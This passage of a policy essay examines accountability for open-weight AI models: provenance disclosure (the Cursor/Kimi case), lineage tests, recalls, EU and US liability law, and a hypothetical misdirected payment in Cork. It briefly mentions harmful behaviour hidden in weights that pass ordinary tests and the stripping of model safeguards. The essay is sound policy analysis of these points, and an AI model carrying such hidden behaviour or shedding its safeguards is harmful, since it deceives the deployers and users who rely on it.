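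The committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. Both would help with tracking.

The Trump administration has considered a simpler measure, which would require companies to post their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November 18. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb responded that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese ones. This is compatible with 80,000 exchanges a day, and a list of models would not show which of them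 a company used most.

A disclosure rule also assumes that the company knows which models it uses. A company that buys a finished AI product may not.

### What Cursor's customers knew

On March 19, 2026, Cursor launched a model called Composer 2, promoting it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) reports that Cursor had more than a million daily users and that the announcement did not mention the model's origin. Within hours, an independent developer found evidence in responses from Cursor's interface that Composer 2 was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

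Cursor's co-founder then acknowledged that not naming the base model had been a mistake, and Moonshot described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership". Yuskeselieva reported both statements on March 26, within a week of the launch. In November the House committees repeated that the connection had become public only through the outside developer, and cited Anysphere's own technical report as evidence for it.

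So the companies in the chain apparently knew which model was running. Anysphere had chosen it as the base model, Moonshot had authorised its use, and Fireworks AI, which hosted Kimi K2.5 for Cursor, knew what it was serving. Cursor's customers did not know, and they found out from a clue that Anysphere could have removed.

How much this matters depends on the fault. A customer whose code broke could complain to Anysphere, which knew enough to investigate. But a customer who had read a warning about Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to connect it with Composer 2, and a company that had decided not to use Chinese models would have had no reason to avoid the product.

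Disclosure often fails without anyone trying to hide anything. Yuskeselieva cites an audit by Jewitt and colleagues of 124,278 chains linking datasets, models and applications. Of the models with a permissive licence label, 95.8% lacked the licence text that the licence required. Even when a model came with a proper notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved it. Those were copyright notices, but developers could easily neglect a bill of materials in the same way if they have to copy it by hand. An audit by Stalnaker and colleagues, which Yuskeselieva also cites, found much better compliance among applications on GitHub than on Hugging Face. Developers customarily put a licence file in the main folder on GitHub, while on Hugging Face they usually just add a label to the model's page.

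### Signatures, inventories and lineage tests

Digital signatures, inventories such as a bill of materials, and lineage tests can help an investigator who cannot rely on disclosure. Lineage tests compare two models to estimate whether one descends from the other. The table shows what a Cursor customer could have learned from each method on the day of the launch. The entries are inferences from how the methods work.

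| Method | What a customer could have learned about Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Signature on the model file | Nothing directly, since customers never received the file; for anyone who did, that Anysphere had issued it, but not where the base came from |
| Inventory | That Kimi K2.5 was the base, if Anysphere had listed it |
| Lineage test on the weights | Nothing directly; Anysphere or its host could have run it |
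| Lineage test through the public interface | That Composer 2 probably descended from Kimi K2.5, if the tester had thought to compare them |

Quantising a model also makes signatures less useful for tracing faults, because it changes the file and the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the quantised copy has to sign the new file. The signatures can still form a useful chain if everyone signs their copy and names the file they started from. But a signed file on a host's disk does not prove that the host used it for a particular reply.

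The network equipment company Cisco has released a free lineage test called the Model Provenance Kit. It first compares two models' basic designs, which is quick, and then compares their tokenisers and weights if the result is unclear. Fine-tuning usually leaves many patterns in the weights recognisable, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent even if it has been renamed. The test works only on models whose weights the tester can download.

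In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this kit and a separate method from the company VAIL on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA states that it built some of these on Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own models, so the researchers could check the results against those stated origins. Techzine reports that both methods put the models in the right order, with the Qwen-based ones most similar to Qwen.

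The signal was fairly weak, though. Qwen models made up 12% of Cisco's catalogue and 20.9% of the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotrons. With VAIL's larger catalogue, the corresponding figures were 14.9% and 28.1%. Qwen models were nearly twice as common among the closest matches as chance would predict, but most of the closest matches were other models. Cisco accepts that a match does not prove descent and recommends treating it as a reason to question the supplier.

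Tests that need only a public interface would be more useful to customers. Yuskeselieva describes one by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena that achieved 90 to 95% precision on benchmarks with more than 600 models. Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, would fall in a search where true descendants were rare.

Suppose a test detects 90% of a model's descendants and wrongly flags 10% of unrelated models. If half the models in a benchmark are descendants, 90% of the test's positive results are correct. But if the test is used to screen 1,000 products, of which 50 contain the model, it finds 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 positive results, about a third, are correct. That is good enough for choosing which products to inspect more closely, but a poor basis for publicly accusing anyone.

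Knowing a model's lineage helps with ordinary faults too. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that, without knowing the lineage, investigators cannot tell whether a problem began in the model, its parent or the fine-tuning. If they know the parent and its weights are public, they can run the same prompts on the parent and the derivative. A fault that appears only in the derivative probably came from a later change, and whoever made the derivative is the first person to ask. If the parent has the fault too, every other model derived from it may need checking.

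### Replacing a part and recalling it everywhere

Once a deployer has traced a fault to a model, it can usually stop using that model. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. This is close to the 24 weeks Vodafone allowed for integrating a new radio unit. The comparison is loose, but in both cases much of the work is presumably retesting everything around the part.

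Removing a part from every system in a country is a different task. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Some operators, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Sharma (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, so Congress had to provide another $3 billion, and the work remains unfinished after six years.

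The operators at least know what they have to remove. Each base station has an address, an electricity bill and an invoice. Even the radios that Dish abandoned in 2026 are on sites whose owners know about them. An inspector can visit a site and confirm that the equipment has gone.

Nobody can make such a visit for a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner admit that weights are much harder to trace. A developer that discovers a serious fault can take down the files, publish a corrected version and ask others to switch. It cannot delete the copies people already have, or even identify everyone who has one.

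The reach of a recall depends on the size of the model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that developers anywhere can copy, modify and distribute them. But K3 is so large that most users depend on a hosting company to run it. If the main hosts stopped serving it, many users would lose access the same day. Moonshot's licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which should give Moonshot a list of the most important companies to warn.

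A recall of a smaller model could leave many derivatives and copies behind. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March. If Alibaba asked their makers to withdraw them all and 99% complied, about 1,000 would remain, along with any copies that users had already downloaded.

For many users this permanence is an advantage, because a developer cannot remotely disable a downloaded model or force an unwanted update on it. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, but a restriction could affect only future releases, since the existing weights are already abroad.

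### Sharma's argument about the telecoms analogy

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks Washington has applied the Huawei precedent to the wrong thing. She agrees that the precedent doesn't work for the weight file. A government can copy the file, run it on its own machines and keep it forever, and no one can embargo or remove it like radio equipment.

But weights need chips, data centres, software and trained people, and she argues that the precedent holds for these. In her account, Huawei's power came from being the supplier that countries had to return to, rather than from espionage, since there is no publicly confirmed case of a state exploiting a Huawei backdoor to spy. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power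 that it had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some.

Sharma sees the same pattern around open-weight models. In 2025, Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" project that ran a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. Huawei launched a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. Adopters may also come to depend on the next release, which a developer or its government can withhold.

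She concedes that the dependence is still shallow. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry can switch to an American model within months. Malaysia's government retracted its announcement within a day under US pressure, which suggests that Washington has plenty of influence too. American companies also give models away to attract business. Her argument is therefore partly a forecast. She says it would be confirmed if adapted models, tools and trained engineers built up around Chinese models faster than countries could move away from them.

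The House committees' evidence partly supports her. Airbnb runs Qwen on infrastructure from US-based providers and pays Alibaba nothing, so a company can adopt the weights without the rest of the Chinese package. But DoorDash's six-month estimate shows that a free part can become hard to replace once a company has built around it, regardless of who owns the machines.

Sharma writes about power between countries, but her distinction also applies to tracing. Like base stations, the surrounding parts have owners, addresses and contracts. An investigator can find the data centre but would still need the host's cooperation to learn which weights were running there.

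### Objections to restricting open models

Officials have considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Many signatories have a commercial interest. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, and Meta has released open weights.

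Their position has independent support, however. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchases, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also argues against a ban on advanced Chinese models, though he thinks ignoring their risks would be equally wrong.

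A ban would also mainly restrict the wrong people. It would bind companies like Airbnb, which answered the committees' questions and used US-based providers. The committees say that using such providers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Someone who wanted to use a model in an attack could keep a copy. Independent researchers, who can examine open weights for flaws, might lose access to some of the most widely used models.

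Companies would also need something to use instead. In the most recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, sees this as a reason for government to act. He told Smalley that companies driven by cost will "as always, ignore security and safety issues". The experience with Huawei equipment in rural networks supports his claim about companies.

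The committees recommend a programme to build American open-weight models and a partial ban on Chinese-developed ones. The ban would cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a limited waiver process for the federal part. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on downloads, because the government knows who its contractors are, but contractors would also have to know what is in the products they buy. If the ban had been in force on the morning of March 19, a federal contractor could have broken it unknowingly by using Composer 2, unless the rules had also required Anysphere to name the base model.

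## How law and contract divide responsibility among suppliers

When a mobile network fails in Britain, the regulator, Ofcom, deals with the operator and does not first need to know which supplier made the faulty part. The operator then tries to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. An open-weight AI system has no equivalent of the operator. The new AI laws put most of their duties on the companies that develop the largest models, and everyone else relies mainly on whatever terms they have agreed with one another.

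### The operator answers first

The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires anyone who runs a public network to identify and reduce the risks of a "security compromise" and to prepare for one. The term covers anything that compromises the network's availability, performance or functionality, so a bad software update can qualify as well as an attack. If a compromise has a significant effect, the operator must tell Ofcom as soon as it reasonably can. Ofcom can fine an operator that breaches its security duties up to 10% of its relevant turnover.

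These duties do not bind the maker of a radio unit. Regulations that followed in 2022 require the operator to use its contracts to make suppliers reduce the risks they create, let the operator monitor their work on its network, and help it resolve incidents. The operator must also have a written plan for carrying on if a supplier stops supplying.

A code of practice, first issued in December 2022, gives more detailed guidance. For example, under the code, operators should keep logs from their most sensitive equipment for 13 months. Departing from the code is not in itself illegal, but Ofcom can require an operator to explain why it did so.

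The rules probably also help operators negotiate. A supplier might refuse one customer access to its logs, but every large British operator now has to ask for much the same terms. The housing association can also ask its host for logs, but the host has no reason to expect the same request from anyone else.

The government took this approach even with Huawei. In October 2022 it used the Act to legally direct 35 operators to remove the company's equipment, and they would face the fines if they didn't.

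A failure at BT illustrates how an operator's responsibility works in practice. In June 2023, a mistake in a configuration file helped bring down BT's emergency call service, and nearly 14,000 calls to 999 failed. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million under other rules, mainly because it was badly prepared for such a failure. An operator with a duty to prepare for failures gains little by showing that someone else wrote the file.

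In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for up to 32 million people who used O2's network. O2 gave its customers credit for the lost service, whether or not they knew that Ericsson was involved. According to press reports, O2 planned to seek up to £100 million from Ericsson.

An operator may recover much less than it loses, because supply contracts usually cap the supplier's liability. In a multi-vendor RAN, the operator must also show which supplier breached its contract, and the suppliers may dispute that for months. The 2021 Act lets subscribers and anyone else who suffers a loss sue the operator, but only with Ofcom's consent, and the operator has a defence if it took all reasonable steps.

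### What AI suppliers promise each other

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek has released many of its models under the MIT licence. Both licences, which long predate language models, offer the work "as is", without warranty, and disclaim liability for the damage it causes.

A company that redistributes work licensed under Apache 2.0 may sell its own warranty, but it alone is responsible for that warranty and must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. A host that promises its customers reliable payments therefore cannot make the laboratory that released the model responsible for that promise.

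The disclaimers are fair when a volunteer gives code away, but less obviously fair when a developer also sells access to the model and uses the free release to attract customers. They are terms between the supplier and whoever accepts the licence, so they may not protect the supplier against a tenant who has never seen them. Many countries also do not enforce disclaimers of liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

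Hosts' contracts with their customers commonly limit the host's liability to the fees the customer paid over a recent period, such as 12 months. That makes sense for a service that costs a fraction of a cent per question, but an answer can lead to a mistake that costs far more than the customer paid.

### The EU's duties on model providers

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

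These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps) is presumed to have "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

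Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties and from the need for a representative. Their developers therefore have no duty to write instructions for the companies that build on a model, although better instructions would have helped the engineer who debugged Kimi K2. The EU reasons that an open release already makes the necessary information public. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore make the exemption conditional on public information about how to use the model, which "may include the appropriate configuration". That arguably covers a chat template, but because of the word "may", a developer that documented its template badly could still argue that it had complied.

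Many open-weight models will not qualify. According to the European Commission (2025), a model does not qualify if its licence requires large users to obtain further permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). Kimi K3 would probably not qualify either, because Moonshot requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

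A host is not usually a provider. In the Commission's example, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. A company that rents out a model already on the EU market is presumably in a similar position to the repository, though the guidelines do not settle every case.

If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider of the model. Tencent, for instance, has released some of its Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the EU. A small software company that overlooked this term could take on a model developer's duties without knowing the model as well as its developer does.

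### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Very few will. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion parameters in use for each:

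6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

The threshold is a third of this, or 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same parameters as the original training, so the two can be compared by token count, and a modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A consultancy that trains the model on 100 million tokens of a client's invoices reaches about one fifty-thousandth of it.

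The test is, oddly, stricter for a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold then falls to a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. For Kimi K2, this is about 30 times lower than the usual threshold, but the consultancy would still be far below it.

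A volunteer who makes a quantised copy would not count as a provider either, since quantisation needs little or no training. This seems right for harmless changes, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards uses a tiny share of the original compute but changes the risk a great deal. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as only indicative, so a person who does this could still be called a provider. However, the Commission's FAQ treats the figure as decisive and tells developers that most fine-tuning will fall outside the rules.

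The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes.

### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for complete systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 25 determines who is responsible when several companies contribute to such a system. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the original wording, under which a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A lender that turned a general assistant into a tool for scoring loan applicants would become a provider.

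Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the suppliers of its parts, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Mobile operators have a similar responsibility under British law. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, so the maintainers of an open-source inference engine do not need to sign such an agreement. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even open-source ones.

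That seems hard to apply to a model with thousands of unknown users. A laboratory cannot negotiate with them all, though it could publish standard terms. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in April 2026 to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Their position is not law, but it suggests they thought the original wording required too little of developers.

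None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models.

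### The new Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act go to public funds rather than to people harmed by the system. Compensation falls under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. She can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and the maker of a component whose defect made the product defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to work, so a host might count as a component maker. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as its manufacturer.

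When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies have to settle their shares among themselves. A licence disclaimer does not protect them from the victim's claim. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. These powers could matter a great deal when only the host knows which template it was running.

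The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software, and the volunteer who wrote it is not. This is sensible when the volunteer has no money and made no promises. Courts will find it harder to decide whether the exemption covers a laboratory that gives away model weights partly to win customers for its paid service.

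The directive is much narrower in what it compensates. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the housing association's tenant could not use it to recover a month's lost rent even if she lived in the EU.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for financial loss therefore depend on each country's own law.

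### American rules and proposals

U.S. law is still unclear about who pays when an AI system causes harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developers should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who has to pay for damage by AI agents, or on how careful a developer has to be. The question is harder because the developer and the deployer both influence what a model does.

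The state laws deal with transparency rather than compensation, so they do not settle how responsibility is divided among suppliers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Kimi K2 took about 3% of that. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured person cannot sue under it.

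New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties for large developers and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. All three laws target developers and impose no duties on a host or deployer that did not train the model.

The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

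The White House has also considered making hosts liable. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed such an order the year before. It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who worried about slowing innovation blocked it, along with several other proposed restrictions. The release of Kimi K3 revived interest in a ban, but the voluntary testing framework that the administration adopted in August does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November, officials were discussing a milder disclosure rule, which AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) calls a "name and shame" campaign.

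The table shows whom each measure covers as of early December 2026. Some entries for hosts and modifiers are inferences, because the texts do not mention those groups directly.

| Measure | Status | Developer | Modifier | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, with an exemption for some open models | Only after a very large change | Usually no | Rarely, for example if the developer excluded the EU |
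| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | As supplier of a part | Yes, after a substantial change to the system | As supplier of a service | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Yes, if the release is commercial | Yes, after a substantial change | Possibly, as a component maker | Only if it also makes or imports the product |
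| California SB 53 | In force | Only of the largest models | Doubtful | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Only large ones | Doubtful | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Only large ones | Doubtful | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Not its main target |
| Order on hosting Chinese models | Considered in 2025 and dropped | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, if it runs the model itself |

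### A wrong payment in Cork

Suppose a furniture importer in Cork, Ireland, uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent runs on an open-weight model that a consultancy fine-tuned on the importer's paperwork. A hosting company runs the model for €300 a month.

One night the host installs a new chat template with a mistake in it. When the agent looks up two suppliers at once, the template attaches each result to the wrong request. The next morning the agent needs to pay a timber firm €48,000, but it receives the account details of a haulier that went bankrupt the week before, and sends the money there. Neither the payment software nor the bank flags the payment, because the request is correctly formatted and the account name matches the account number.

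Probably nobody has to report this error to a regulator. Paying invoices is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses do not apply yet. Only the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and a mistaken payment of €48,000 is unlikely to count as one. The importer is not a bank, so the reporting rules for financial firms do not apply to it. Unless the mix-up also exposed personal data, the host can correct the template without telling anyone. Nobody has a duty to warn its other customers, who may also have made wrong payments that morning.

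American law would not close this gap. The state laws concern catastrophic risks from very large models. According to Eastland, a new federal task force announced in October that "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but it was addressing developers, and the developer of this model knows nothing about the payment.

The importer could consider suing several parties, but it has few good claims. The developer and the engine's maintainers did nothing wrong and disclaimed liability. The consultancy's fine-tuning worked, so the consultancy is responsible only if it promised a complete working agent. The Product Liability Directive does not help, because the importer is a company and its loss is financial. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because Irish courts, like those in other common-law countries, are reluctant to award damages for purely financial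 loss.

That leaves the contract with the host. If it limits liability to the last 12 months' fees, the importer can recover at most €3,600 from the host, or 7.5% of its loss. The importer can also claim the money back from the haulier, but only alongside the haulier's other creditors.

The importer needs evidence to win even the €3,600. It can show from its own records that the right bank details left its database, but only the host can show what the template did with them, and the host may not have kept the old version. The importer could ask a court to order disclosure, but few companies would go to court over such a small sum. The host has no legal duty to keep these records or to hand them over without a court order. A British mobile operator in the same position would have had to secure its supplier's cooperation in the contract.

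The importer still owes the timber firm €48,000. If it recovers the maximum from the host and nothing from the haulier, it loses €44,400 over a mistake it did not make and could not see. The accountability gap here comes mainly from the host's contract rather than from difficulty in tracing the fault. Even if everyone agrees that the host was responsible, the contract relieves it of most of the cost.

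A physical loss, even a small one, could lead to more accountability than a large wrong payment. Suppose the same template error made a home heating controller switch off a safety limit, and the boiler caught fire. From December 9, the homeowner could claim under the directive against the maker of a newly sold controller, and perhaps against the host. She could ask the court to order disclosure, and the €3,600 limit would not apply to her claim.

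### Who should bear the loss?

Holding the deployer responsible for everything comes closest to the telecoms arrangement. It gives a tenant or patient a single party to pursue, and it puts pressure on the organisation that decides what the system may do. If the importer had required a person to approve every payment above €10,000, someone might well have noticed the haulier's name, regardless of who wrote the template.

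But a deployer can do little about faults further up the supply chain. Nobel and colleagues' *Open-Access AI* points out that outsiders cannot properly repair flaws that come from a model's architecture or training data, and may have to go back to the developer, much as they would with a closed model. Mobile operators cope with a similar problem because they are large and regulations require them to get certain terms from their suppliers. A law that copied the operator's liability without requiring such terms would make the housing association fully responsible without giving it any leverage over its suppliers.

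The EU divides duties along the supply chain according to what each party is best placed to do. The developer documents the model, the host would look after the template, and the deployer sets the payment limits. The principle is attractive, but in practice the thresholds and exemptions leave out some of the parties who matter most, including the host in Cork and the person who strips out a model's safeguards.

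Sharing the cost is also difficult if one party cannot pay. Suppose a court found the host 60% responsible for the €48,000, the importer 30% for having no payment limit and the consultancy 10% for not warning it. If each pays only its own share and the host is insolvent, €28,800 goes unpaid. If the consultancy has to cover the host's share as well, it pays €33,600 despite being only 10% responsible. The Product Liability Directive protects the victim in cases like this. It softens the effect on small software suppliers by letting a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover its losses from them.

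Holding hosts liable has practical advantages, since a host has an address and a contract with its customer and controls many of the settings that cause trouble. It need not be too expensive either. If a host has 1,000 customers like the importer and one of them loses €48,000 each year, full liability costs €48 per customer, or 1.3% of an annual bill of €3,600. The host could easily add that €48 to its prices.

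A shared mistake is more dangerous. If the faulty template caused 50 such payments in one morning, the host would owe €2.4 million, two-thirds of its annual revenue from these customers. A small host would need insurance, and insurers are wary of customers who may all make a claim on the same day. Some hosts would leave the market, and the large cloud companies would probably gain.

The order that the White House considered in 2025 was much harsher than this. It would have made hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models, even for failures that were not their fault. No careful host could honestly give that guarantee, because researchers have hidden harmful behaviour in weights that pass ordinary tests. The effect would have been considerable, since the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese, according to AsiaOne.

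A rule about hosts would also have little effect on companies that run models for themselves. Thomson Reuters says it has substantially retrained Alibaba's Qwen and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure, so it is the modifier, host and deployer, and already bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make even an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

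A narrower rule for hosts looks more promising. It would make them liable for their own changes and require them to record each change and give the record to any affected customer. If hosts also could not cap their liability at a trivial amount, the importer would have recovered most of its money. If the deployer also answered to the public, the AI chain would be fairly close to the arrangement between a mobile operator and its suppliers. The rule would still not cover flaws in the weights, for which only the developer would be worth suing.

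### Would liability deter open release?

The developer of a closed model can charge its customers for the risk of a lawsuit. The developer of an open-weight model earns nothing from most of its users and cannot fix their copies. If courts held it liable for whatever strangers did with the weights, it would sensibly stop releasing them. Customers would then have fewer alternatives to a handful of closed laboratories. Developers beyond the reach of American courts might keep releasing theirs, which would leave American users more dependent on Chinese models.

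California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have let the attorney general sue developers of very large models over catastrophic harm. Meta and other opponents warned that it would discourage open releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although his main objection was that it singled out models by size rather than by use. SB 53, which became law in 2025, contains no comparable liability for harm.

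The Trump administration's supporters disagree about this argument, and sometimes one supporter holds views on both sides. Eastland reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, would rather rely on liability under existing law than on new AI rules. According to Axios, he has also accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. These positions are compatible only if an open developer's liability has limits.

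A developer could be held responsible for the files and instructions it released, and for defects it knew about and concealed, but not for harm caused by someone else's changes. Under that rule, it would owe nothing in the Cork case. The Product Liability Directive already draws similar lines. It exempts non-commercial open-source software and protects a component maker when the fault lies in the design of the larger product. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that policymakers should consider each component of a model separately instead of asking whether the whole model is open. A developer might then have stricter duties for its template, which it can correct at any time, than for weights that it cannot take back.

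There is little evidence yet of how developers respond to legal duties. The EU's duties did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, but the Commission could not impose fines until the following week, and the duties do not require developers to compensate victims. Liability for a large loss could have a much stronger effect.

Limits of this kind also don't settle the hardest case, in which a developer releases a powerful model and can foresee that somebody will remove its safeguards. If a court decided that the release itself was careless, the developer could not escape liability by showing that someone else had made the change, and it would have good reason to keep its next model closed. That would be a loss if the model were mostly useful for routine tasks such as sorting invoices, but many lawmakers would welcome the developer's caution if the model could write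 working exploits without human help.
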